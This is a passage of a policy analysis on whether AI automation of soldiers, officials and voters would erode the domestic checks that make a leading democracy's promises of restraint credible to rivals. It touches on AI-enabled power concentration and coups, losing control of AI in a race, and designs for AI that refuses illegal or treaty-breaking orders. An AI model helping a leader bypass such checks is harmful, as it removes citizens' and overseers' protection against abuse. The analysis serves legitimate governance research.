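Most officials now have much more modest tools, which may save them time but don't stop them from seeing a plan or objecting to it. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million military and civilian staff. In a British trial in 2024, 20,000 civil servants used an AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day.

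A Pentagon pilot programme announced in October 2026 will use AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). This is closer to the work that matters for a promise of restraint. According to the memo behind the programme, outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying documents have caused "dysfunction". Software could release old secrets faster than people do. It could also withhold information more thoroughly, and officials who never handled a document would not know it existed.

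Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can spread an unlawful policy before anyone stops it. From 2016 the government used software to estimate welfare recipients' earnings from averaged tax records, then demanded repayments without the checks that staff used to make. The software did simple arithmetic and was not AI. Some staff still involved in the work warned that the method was wrong, but the scheme continued until a court challenge stopped it in 2019, and the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. A court challenge would come too late to stop a sudden attack.

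Some new rules keep people involved. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 holds developers fully accountable for code that AI writes and requires a person to approve AI-written changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That reviewer might find a secret loyalty in the code. The guidance covers software development but not the planning of military operations.

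### Voters with no soldiers to mourn

According to CSIS, Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, and the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue its crew of two. If the aircraft had been uncrewed, there would have been no one to rescue or for Iran to capture.

Political scientists have studied for decades how voters react to the deaths of their own soldiers. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold:

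fall in support ≈ 15 × log₁₀(casualties)

By this rule, a war with 100 casualties loses about 30 points of support and one with 10,000 loses about 60. The first casualties therefore do much more political damage than later ones, so a government would gain the most by avoiding them. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later argued in *Success Matters* (2006) that Americans' tolerance for casualties in Iraq depended mainly on whether they expected to win. Under either explanation, a quick victory by machines would satisfy voters.

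Voters also think about who will have to fight. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in *Drafting Support for War* (2011) that Americans were less willing to support a war if it would be fought with conscripts. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found in survey experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) that respondents supported an attack more if it used drones than if it used ground troops. The advantage over piloted aircraft, which already put few soldiers at risk, was much smaller, and support also depended on the attack's purpose. The largest change in public support may therefore have come with air power, and AI would add most in wars that would otherwise need soldiers on the ground.

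The American drone campaign in Pakistan, with more than 400 strikes from 2004 to 2018, fits these results. In a 2015 Pew survey, 58 percent of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists in countries such as Pakistan and 35 percent disapproved. But many who approved would have supported attacks on al-Qaeda by any method, so the campaign can't show how voters would react to a drone attack on a country that the United States had promised to leave alone.

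Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States appeared to gain. But in a 2016 experiment by Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace, Americans supported drone strikes less after reading that the strikes violated international law. If a leader broke a promise made in a ratified treaty, critics could likewise argue that this violated international law, whether or not any American soldier was in danger.

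Drones may also make some crises less dangerous. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Donald Trump cancelled a retaliatory strike because he thought that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg saw the same pattern in war games with national security professionals, who were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions, but retaliated less when they lost a drone. This restraint would help a rival that had shot down a drone, but not one that the leader had already decided to attack.

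An uncrewed attack spares the attacker's own people only if the victim can't strike back. Even if the United States risked no soldiers, Russia or China could kill millions of Americans with nuclear weapons, so American voters would still have a strong reason to fear a war. That would change if AI let the leading state destroy or block those weapons, but whether it could is the most disputed part of the case for a decisive strategic advantage.

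### Voters who pay less than their share

Jonathan Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that democracies can become more aggressive when they replace soldiers with equipment. Soldiers' deaths fall on ordinary families, while richer people pay more of the taxes that buy equipment. In an unequal democracy, a voter with a typical income can therefore pay less than an equal share of what a war costs. Caverley uses this argument to explain parts of British imperial policy and the American reliance on firepower in Vietnam.

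Suppose a war costs an average of $1,000 per person, and the government pays for it with a tax proportional to income. The typical voter earns 60 percent of the average income, so she pays $600, a discount of $400. If she thinks victory is worth $800 to her, she supports the war. If everyone instead bore an equal $1,000 burden, in taxes or military service, she would oppose it.

AI could make the discount larger. If companies that own AI earned most of the income and paid most of the taxes, a typical voter might pay $100 for the same war and support it for a much smaller gain. But people who lost their wages to AI might want the government to spend the money on them. Caverley's theory also assumes voters believe the war will bring them something. Many Americans thought the 2026 war with Iran had raised their petrol prices, and no change in military technology would have prevented that.

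### Governments that no longer need their citizens

In Caverley's account, voters still control the government, but AI might also let a government ignore them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep economies and states working in their interest partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because states and companies depend on their work. This dependence gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the dependence because they have never seen a society without it. They argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented.

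The dependence is still very strong. The share of American national income going to workers has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century, and income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Nothing like the world Kulveit and colleagues describe exists yet, and their paper makes an argument about incentives without measuring the change.

States that live on oil are the nearest thing to a test. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, and one explanation he proposed was that governments with little need for taxes face less demand for representation. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that increasing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway, which was a democracy when it found oil and still is one, is a better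 comparison for the United States than a monarchy that became rich from oil. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so its experience can't show what would happen if AI replaced them in all these roles.

Citizens whose labour nobody needed could still keep their power, as long as elections decided who governed. Most pensioners have stopped working and none would fight, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. But elections decide who governs only because officials count the votes honestly and soldiers obey the winner. If a leader could replace those officials and soldiers with machines that obeyed her, voters would lose their power even if they still cared about the promise.

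A rival would lose one of its protections if voters either stopped minding an attack on it or no longer had the power to punish the leader for one. Kulveit and colleagues expect the process they describe to be gradual, so a rival might see it coming, although it would find it hard to tell when the change had happened.

### Laws that apply only when troops fight

The sixty-day limit in the 1973 War Powers Resolution applies when a president introduces "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities. In 2011 Obama's lawyers cited the low danger to American forces in arguing that the Libyan campaign did not qualify. The Trump administration made a similar argument in the autumn of 2025, by which time its strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs had killed more than sixty people. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that the limit did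 not apply. An administration official said that drones carried out most of the strikes and were launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans.

New legislation could leave the same gap. One reform bill defines armed conflict as combat "involving members of the armed forces". A soldier who steers a drone from a base in Nevada is presumably involved in combat. A drone that the CIA operates, or an autonomous weapon that a contractor maintains and that picks its own targets, might involve no member of the armed forces at the moment of attack. The president's lawyers would be the first to decide whether the definition applied, and the attack could be over before anyone challenged them. Lawmakers can write a broader definition. In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that counted lethal force as hostilities even if the United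 States deployed it remotely, but Congress did not pass it.

Some laws already cover uncrewed attacks. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees of Congress within 48 hours about many lethal operations outside declared war zones, and about sensitive cyber operations. These laws require notice after an attack but don't give Congress the power to block an attack beforehand. The Constitution's clause on declaring war doesn't mention troops, so a court could read it to include a war fought by machines, though courts have usually avoided ruling on such questions.

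### Why military AI might need more people

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that AI will make military organizations "more reliant on people, not less". Current AI makes predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. These predictions depend on good data and on people's judgement about what to predict and what to do with the answer. Lindsay reasons from economics that as predictions become cheaper, data and judgement become more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

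Companies can supply both because they work under stable laws and do similar things many times. War is rare, enemies deceive one another, and governments argue about what they are fighting for. Lindsay recalls David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on Ronald Reagan's planned missile defences. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it had to work. A leader planning to disarm a nuclear rival in one surprise attack would have the same problem. Even with perfectly obedient machines, she might hold back because she couldn't be sure they would succeed.

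Ukraine supports part of Lindsay's case. Its main battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers, and grew as front-line units asked for new functions, according to CSIS. People keep adapting the software, and each drone strike still needs several people. But Lindsay, writing in 2023, described artificial general intelligence as science fiction and assumed that judgement would remain a human task. AI systems have improved greatly since then. If they learned to judge as well as commanders do, his argument would lose its main support.

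An army could employ more people than ever and still have fewer who could stop or expose an attack on a rival that the government had promised not to carry out. To do either, a person has to understand the order. A technician who repairs a data link, or a contractor who labels images, can help prepare the attack without knowing its target or that the government made the promise.

A check on a government could fail well before AI ended the government's dependence on soldiers, officials or voters. In the illustrative model, whose numbers are invented, the leader's total from breaking her promise was −1, so she kept it. Suppose automation cut the chance that someone blocked her order from 50 to 45 percent, the chance that the public learned of it from 80 to 70 percent, and the cost of fighting from 2 to 1.5. Any one of these changes alone would raise her total to −0.5, and she would still keep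 the promise. All three together would raise it to 0.5, and she would break it.

Lindsay expects AI to work best where institutions are strong and tasks are routine, and he lists administration, logistics and intelligence analysis among the most promising uses. His doubts about robot armies therefore give a rival more reason to expect a government to keep depending on soldiers than on officials. He also expects AI to be especially useful for censorship and surveillance at home, including in democracies with authoritarian tendencies. A government could use AI this way to identify people who leaked its plans and discourage others from protesting, even if it had no autonomous weapons.

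## Would a leading state then lose its credibility?

The argument that AI would cost a leading democracy its credibility has five steps:

1. Rivals believe a democracy's promises of restraint partly because of its domestic checks.
2. Those checks work because the government needs people to fight, administer, pay taxes and vote.
3. AI could end that need.
4. Rivals would notice.
5. Rivals would therefore believe the leading state's promises less.

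Some of these steps have much better support than others. The argument also leaves out that AI could make breaking the promise far more rewarding, which is another reason belief in it could fall.

### Weaker checks or a larger prize

In the illustrative model, a leader breaks her promise if (1 − q)G − pA − C is positive. G is the prize, q is the chance of a block, p is the chance of exposure, A is the political penalty and C is the cost of fighting. The total was −1 with the original invented figures, so she kept her promise.

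Suppose machines take over most of the work of soldiers and officials, so that the chance of a block falls from 50 to 10 percent, the chance that the public learns falls from 80 to 40 percent, and the cost of fighting falls from 2 to 0.5. The total rises to 6.5, and she breaks the promise. If instead every check stays as it was but AI raises the prize from 10 to 50, the total rises to 19.

| | q | p | C | G | Leader's total | She keeps the promise only if q is above |
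| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Weaker checks | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| Larger prize | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 50 | 19 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 | 42.5 | 0.95 |

With these figures, the larger prize damages credibility more than the weaker checks do. In the earlier example of fourteen people who might each stop an order, each would need about a 14 percent chance of stopping it to protect the promise against a prize of 50, compared with under 4 percent for a prize of 10.

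Replacing the leader's soldiers and officials with AI weakens the checks on her, but this changes her decision only when the prize is between about 2.8 and 12. In that range she attacks with the weaker checks and holds back with the original ones. Above 12 she attacks either way, so a government that kept every soldier, official and voter in place could still lose its credibility if rivals thought the prize had become large enough.

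Governments have given one another reason to think so. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* quotes the claim in the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power", and Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

The prize, G, could also shrink, because it is only what the leader gains beyond what she would have had by keeping her word. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives this as one reason a dominant United States might leave China alone. In a confrontation, the United States could divert resources from very rapid growth at home and lose the gains from trade. A country that AI is making rich has less need to take anything from its neighbours. But it may still fear that a rival left alone will catch up, and that fear would raise the value of attacking while it could.

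### Why the political penalty may be too small

Patell and Guest identify two problems that a decisive strategic advantage would create for any promise of restraint. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that how the United States behaves while other countries can constrain it is poor evidence of how it would behave once they can't. The second is that penalties that seem heavy now may come to seem light. If AI made the American economy many times larger, a loss of trade that would hurt badly today might hardly matter.

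Their model has two kinds of government, restrained ones that gain nothing from domination and aggressive ones that gain a lot, and the rival can't tell which kind it faces. Both kinds make the promise, because making it does them no harm and may prevent an attack, so the rival learns nothing from it. The promise can still change what an aggressive government later does, but only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as that government's gain from domination. In the illustrative model, with the original checks and a prize of 50, the penalty would have to rise from 5 to 28.75.

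In the model, making a sacrifice as a gesture of goodwill does not make a government's promise of restraint more credible. An aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one does, so it will make the same sacrifice.

Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could grow large enough, partly because voters might forgive a profitable betrayal. Another reason is that foreign governments hold one another to account mainly because they expect to deal with one another again, and a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care how the others treat it. Patell and Guest think it would still face some penalty, since a government that ruled as a tyrant would give up the goodwill it might have earned by simply outgrowing its rivals. But they think this loss is probably too small to make the promise credible by itself.

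The leading state may even stop trying to make its promises of restraint believable. In Yoder's analysis, a state has reason to reassure a rival only while the rival can protect itself in ways that hurt the state. Once the rival can no longer do that, the stronger state gets larger concessions by exaggerating its willingness to fight.

The type shift problem is that a government which means its promise may be replaced, or may change its mind. Patell and Guest show that the rival will hold off from a preventive attack only if

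chance that a restrained government turns aggressive ≤ cost of attacking now ÷ cost of being subjugated

The rival in the earlier example would lose 30 by attacking and 100 by being betrayed, so it could tolerate up to a 30 percent chance of betrayal. If it counted the permanent loss of its independence as a loss of 300, it could tolerate only 10 percent. With a 5 percent chance of betrayal each year, the cumulative chance would pass 10 percent in the third year and 30 percent in the seventh.

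Elections, one of the main democratic checks, make this problem worse because they can change a government's aims. Power may also change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest suggest that rivals may assume the worst because no official has ever held as much power as a decisive advantage would bring.

They are more hopeful about real rivals than about the one in their model. A real rival would be unsure whether AI can confer a decisive advantage, whether the United States would gain it, and whether the United States would then use it to subjugate the rival. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 50, 60 and 50 percent. The overall chance of subjugation is then 15 percent, and a rival that attacks only when that chance exceeds 30 percent would wait. If AI removes the domestic checks and the chance that the United States would use its advantage rises to 90 percent, the overall chance becomes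 27 percent, and the rival still waits. But if the rival were 80 percent sure that AI can confer such an advantage, losing the checks would raise the overall chance from 24 to 43 percent, and it would attack. A rival that expected to catch up would also need the promise of restraint to last only until then.

### Do rivals rely on the checks at all?

If foreign governments never gave much weight to the domestic checks on American leaders, AI can't reduce American credibility much by weakening those checks. Chinese and Russian leaders have mostly treated Congress and the Pentagon as obstacles to agreements. The Americans in Takei and colleagues' experiment expected dictators to suffer as much for an empty threat as elected leaders would.

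The nearest historical parallel is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. It had a free press, regular elections and, from 1947, an opposition-controlled Congress, and it did not use its monopoly against the Soviet Union. This did not reassure Stalin, who gave his own bomb programme the highest priority. His government also rejected an American plan for international control that would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working.

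But the American nuclear monopoly was never a decisive advantage. The United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe. American restraint in those years therefore doesn't show what a president would do if he had nothing to fear. Stalin's response is better evidence, because it shows how little democratic checks reassured a hostile government when the balance of power turned against it.

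Britain accepted the rise of the United States without a war, but it is hard to credit American institutions for that. Yoder notes that Britain in the late nineteenth century struggled to tell whether the protectionist United States shared its preference for open trade. The two countries quarrelled over several issues in the Western Hemisphere until growing American power settled them in America's favour. Their aims were largely compatible on the broader questions that remained. This explanation relies on compatible aims, not on Congress or the voters.

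Rivals may also have already stopped counting on many of the checks. *Flooding the Zone Foreign Policy Edition*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, described the constraints on Trump that had fallen away early in his second term. His party controlled both chambers of Congress, he had great sway over the party, and his administration had cut deeply into the federal bureaucracy. The result was more foreign policy change than is usual for a democracy.

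Suppose a rival in the illustrative model had always put the chance of a block at 20 percent instead of 50. It would have expected a total of 2, and therefore a betrayal, before AI changed anything, so automation would give it no new reason to attack.

This objection is strong against the claim that AI would destroy a lot of existing trust, but weaker against the claim that AI would stop trust from ever being rebuilt. Voters and legislators can regain lost power, as Congress partly did after the Vietnam War, but if machines replaced the soldiers and officials, an election would not bring them back.

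### Could formal institutions survive automation?

Congress's authority comes from the Constitution and doesn't depend on anyone's labour. Even with a fully automated army, Congress could still refuse funding and hold hearings, courts could still issue orders, and elections could still remove presidents. If engineers built the machines to obey court orders and acts of Congress as well as the president, formal institutions might restrain a leader better than they do now, because the machines would have no careers to lose.

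The legislature and the courts now share the work of restraining a leader with soldiers and officials, who supplied 30 of the 50 percentage points in the chance of a block in the illustrative model. If AI removed those 30 points and nothing else changed, the leader's total would rise from −1 to 2, and she would break the promise. To stop her, the legislature and the courts would have to supply more than 40 points, up from 20. Their record over Libya and Iran, where fighting outlasted the sixty-day limit, suggests that they would find this hard without new powers.

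Formal institutions also depend on people to carry out their decisions. A court order against a president takes effect because officials and officers obey it. If machines controlled by the president did these jobs, Congress could pass a law against an attack and have nobody to enforce it. So the objection holds only if the machines follow the law as a whole, and a foreign government would need some way to know that they did.

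### Would rivals notice?

A rival could follow the visible part of the change fairly easily by reading budgets and announcements and counting data centres and robots. Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely, because its spies are capable and American companies probably can't keep them out.

The checks that matter most for a promise's credibility are harder to see than the weapons. Satellite photographs of a drone fleet don't show whether a general can halt it, or whose orders it would follow in a constitutional crisis. A rival could therefore trust checks that had stopped working and disarm when it shouldn't, or wrongly assume that the checks had gone and attack a government that would have kept its word.

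Two sets of survey experiments show that people abroad respond to news that a democracy is weakening. *Democratic Backsliding Damages Foreign Public Support for Security Cooperation* (Inouye, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 6,000 people in the countries that share intelligence with the United States under the Five Eyes arrangement. News of democratic decline in a partner country reduced their support for sharing intelligence with it. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and colleagues ran three experiments with 11,810 people in twelve countries. Reading about the decline of American democracy made respondents like the United States less, but there was little sign that it made them less willing to cooperate.

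These respondents were citizens of friendly countries, and they learned of the change from the researchers. They were also judging whether to work with a partner, whereas a rival has to judge whether it will be attacked. The experiments are better evidence that foreigners care about democratic decline than that governments in Beijing or Moscow would change their plans because of it.

A rival that did become alarmed would have some evidence to support its fear. Appel and Croco (2024), in *Democratic Backsliding and Foreign Policy*, found that backsliding states are more likely than full democracies to act aggressively toward other states. But leaders who dismantle checks at home may already be more aggressive. Automation could weaken the same checks under a leader who didn't want to weaken them, and her country might not become more aggressive until someone else took office.

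### Nuclear weapons, allies and trade

A rival that can destroy the leading state's cities has less need to trust it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the RAND Corporation, attributes peace between the Cold War superpowers to guaranteed retaliation. Neither could have disarmed the other in a first strike, whatever it had promised. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one side absolute dominance.

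Delaney explains why even very capable AI might fail to remove the threat of retaliation. Governments can protect their nuclear command systems from cyberattack by disconnecting them from outside networks. A swarm of tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads might survive. In the illustrative model, with weaker checks and a prize of 50, the leader would still keep her promise if the expected cost of fighting were above 43. If a nuclear reply would cost her 1,000, a 5 percent chance of one would be enough to stop her.

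Nuclear retaliation is therefore a far stronger protection than any democratic check, for as long as it lasts. But the leading state's promise of restraint matters because rivals fear losing that protection. If AI could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have only the promise to rely on, just when the promise was hardest to keep. Nuclear weapons are also a poor defence against pressure short of war. A much stronger state could push a nuclear-armed rival out of markets and disputed territory one step at a time, and few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over any one step.

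Allies offer less protection. According to Yoder, allies could punish a state for breaking its word to a third country only if they are important to it, are able to leave the alliance, and disapprove of what it did. America's allies might well not meet the last two conditions if the victim were China, since several depend on American protection and some fear China themselves. A state with a decisive advantage might not need allies anyway.

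### The Manhattan Trap

A race for superintelligence could weaken democratic checks long before robots replaced an army. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the proposal that the United States should run a crash programme, like the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. They define superintelligence as an AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept supporters' beliefs that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is self-defeating because it could start a war with rivals who feel threatened, makes losing control of the AI more likely, and could end democracy in the country that wins.

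The last of these bears directly on promises. Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. The controller might be a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely, and that democracy would then depend on the goodwill of a few people. The race adds to this danger because the winner would have to build the system quickly, secretly and without consulting the public.

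In the illustrative model, the secrecy lowers the chance that the public learns of a plan, and the small number of insiders lowers the chance that someone blocks it. Both effects occur while humans still do all the work.

Katzke and Futerman also doubt that the United States could hide such a project from China, because it would use so much electricity, equipment and skilled labour. American voters could therefore know less about the project than Chinese intelligence does. Something like this happened with the original Manhattan Project: Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president in April 1945, and Soviet spies had by then been reporting on it for years. A rival in that position would see that the leading state's power was growing and that its voters and most of its legislators had no part in the decision.

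American democracy survived the Manhattan Project, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. That is some reason to doubt that a secret programme must destroy the checks on a government. But the kind of AI that Katzke and Futerman describe could arrest opponents and run a ministry, and an atomic bomb is of little use for those tasks.

They conclude that two informed states would rather both hold back than race, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. This depends on the low value of winning alone. If the sole winner got 12 instead of 2, each state would do better to race whatever the other did.

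The low figure is plausible for a country that would lose its democracy if it won, but less plausible for the people who would end up in control. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor, but a president or project leader might not see the concentration of power as a loss if they expected to hold that power. The country's interest would prevail over theirs only if democratic checks were already working.

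### Acting before the checks are gone

A rival that foresaw all this would not wait for it to happen. It would care about the checks that would exist once the leading state became dominant, and little about today's, so it might attack a democracy whose promises were still as reliable as ever. The declining state in the numerical example at the start faced the same problem, except that here the rival expects the leading state to lose its restraint as well as gain strength.

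Delaney examines whether China would do this. The essay assesses the stand-off that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, and lists possible Chinese actions from the mildest to the most extreme: cyberattacks on data centres, covert sabotage, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions, including some high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics. The likelihood falls steeply along the list. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence at about 70 percent. If China did expect this, Delaney puts the chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months at about 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives 42 percent, though both estimates are one person's judgement.

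One reason Delaney gives for expecting an attack is that China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty, since Americans have sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged them. Delaney grants that a commitment could help a little, but finds it hard to imagine an advance commitment that would still bind the United States once international pressure no longer worked.

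Katzke and Futerman add that some Americans have described the goal in terms that would alarm a rival. They cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who hoped that military superiority for a coalition of democracies could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They also cite a war game about a race for advanced AI in which the states falling behind regularly resorted to force.

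There are good reasons to think China would hold back. Mazarr points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that no obvious threshold would mark when to attack. According to most reports in early 2026, Chinese experts did not see a moment of defeat approaching. They expected a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. A rival that thinks this way has no reason to attack early, whatever it believes about American voters, though Mazarr allows that a single dramatic advance could change its mind.

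Democratic checks could also make an early attack more tempting. Delaney expects the United States to back down partly because its government would still answer to voters, who would care far more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. A Chinese planner who believed this would have less to fear from sabotaging American data centres. He would also have a reason to do it soon, because an American government that no longer answered to voters might be more willing to fight.

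### If an autocracy led

An autocracy that led in AI would have less credibility to lose than a democracy, but AI could take away what it had. Weeks argues that single-party dictatorships were credible because other powerful people could remove the leader, as Khrushchev's opponents did with the secret police on their side. A ruler with machines loyal to him would not need a secret police force that could change sides, and his country would have no independent courts or elections to restrain him instead.

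China's rivals can learn little about its aims from its record. Its cooperation in the early 2000s did not show whether those aims were friendly. Later, as Yoder describes, China moved from hiding its capabilities and biding its time to openly stressing its willingness to fight over Taiwan and the South China Sea. Its aims there are still unclear. It could want control of the South China Sea for natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national pride, and only some of these would threaten the United States. The United States responded to this uncertainty by hedging rather than attacking.

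Other states might respond differently to a Chinese lead in superintelligence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China neared superintelligence first, and that Xi or Putin would do the same to an American project. Delaney agrees that the reasoning also holds with the two countries' roles reversed, and thinks Russia may have the strongest motive of all, since it can't compete in AI. The temptation to attack first therefore comes mainly from the size of the lead, though the leading state's form of government can increase or reduce it.

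A democracy that fell behind would have checks on starting such an attack, and China might hope they would work. But judging by the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026, an American president would not wait for Congress to approve it.

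## What could take the place of the lost checks?

A replacement for democratic checks would have to restrain a leader who no longer needed other people to carry out her orders. A rival would have to be able to confirm that it worked, and the leading state would have to agree to it. These requirements conflict, because a government gives up the most when it accepts a limit it can't escape and foreigners can inspect. Many proposals also aim to protect the leading state's citizens from their own government, but a measure that does this well may do little for a foreign country.

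### Keeping people in the system

Congress could require human crews on certain weapons, or a named officer's approval for every strike, even after machines could operate without them. A leader would then still need people who might refuse orders or leak them. American nuclear forces already require two officers to act together to launch a land-based missile. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't cover cyberattacks or drones, which a leading state might use to disarm a rival.

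Launch crews are there mainly to prevent an unauthorised launch, not to judge the president's reasons. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. A government can keep its human crews and still choose people who won't refuse. It can also give them so little time that their approval means nothing, as Israeli officers said happened with targets in Gaza.

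A leader would find it harder to get round a lock that needs several keyholders she didn't appoint, such as the leaders of both parties in Congress, a judge and an ally. Suppose each of five keyholders would independently agree to a betrayal 30 percent of the time. A lock that needs three of them would block the betrayal 84 percent of the time, and one that needs four would block it 97 percent of the time. In the illustrative model, a leader facing weakened checks and a prize of 50 keeps her promise only if the chance of a block is above 95 percent, so only the four-key lock would be enough. If the keyholders always voted together, either lock would block the betrayal only 70 percent of the time.

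Allies have shared control of weapons before. From 1959 to 1963 British crews operated sixty American Thor nuclear missiles, and a launch required a British and an American officer to turn separate keys. No state has given such a key to a rival, which could use it to stop the leading state from defending itself.

A rival could check only some of these arrangements. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) suggest three ways to verify limits on military AI: intrusive inspections, restrictions on computing hardware, and limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as a system's size, weight and payload. An aircraft without a cockpit is easy to recognise, but a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second.

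Keeping human crews would slow the leading state's forces and lead to more deaths among its soldiers, and its generals would resist keeping them if a rival were removing its own crews. Its citizens might still think human crews worthwhile, because soldiers are more likely to refuse to fire on their own people than on foreigners. For the same reason, a rival would gain less from the leading state keeping them.

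### Changing the law

Presidents already treat American law as permission to fight for sixty days, so a short attack needs no vote in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require the president at least to consult it before a first strike, which they define as a surprise attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A stronger version would require Congress's consent. Bills to strengthen Congress's role in such decisions failed in 2014, 2021 and 2023.

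The 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. That leaves a gap for attacks carried out by autonomous weapons, and the bill would also miss an attack that was over in a day. A law that defined the attacks it covers by their effect on the target, such as disabling another state's nuclear forces, would be harder to avoid.

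Patell and Guest also propose changes to the secrecy rules. Congress or the Pentagon could bar any weapon derived from AI from waived status, which limits reports to a few members of each committee. The Pentagon could declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. For covert action, Congress could replace the duty to report "in a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline, and end the president's power to keep the full intelligence committees uninformed beyond 180 days. It could also extend notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation amounts to a use of force.

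These reforms would make it more likely that someone outside the executive branch learned of a plan in time to object. The rival would see the new rules but not how well the executive followed them, and legislators sworn to secrecy couldn't tell the rival what they had learned. A president could also adopt a policy against first strikes more quickly by memorandum, but her successor could cancel it the same way.

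A law that requires a vote before an attack has no effect if the machines that carry out the attack ignore it, and machines that obeyed the law would have no reason to refuse an attack it allowed. Effective restraint therefore requires both legal reform and machines that refuse illegal orders.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve their users loyally but refuse to do anything illegal. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and argue that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny. The restraint has to be part of the design because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from having to answer for unlawful acts afterwards. They argue that AI systems can already read and reason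 about laws in ordinary language, with some reliability, and could consult lawyers in hard cases. Programmers would therefore not have to translate each law into code, which earlier scholars assumed would be necessary.

An AI that refused illegal orders would protect citizens where they now depend on soldiers and officials to refuse. It would not falsify an election count or arrest the opposition, just as Soviet commandos would not storm the Russian parliament building in 1991. It would protect a rival state much less, because breaking a promise to a foreign state is often legal at home. But if Congress passed a law requiring its consent to a first strike, the AI would refuse to carry one out without a vote.

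The AI's decision would then depend on whose reading of the law it accepted. If it consulted the president's lawyers, they might say, as they did about Syria in 2018, that a brief strike is not a war in the constitutional sense. If it waited for a court, the court might decline to rule, as courts usually have.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to promises between states. It proposes an AI agent that would carry out its government's instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, the agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply and interpret them, using rulings from a tribunal if the treaty had set one up. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if that risk was higher than the treaty allowed.

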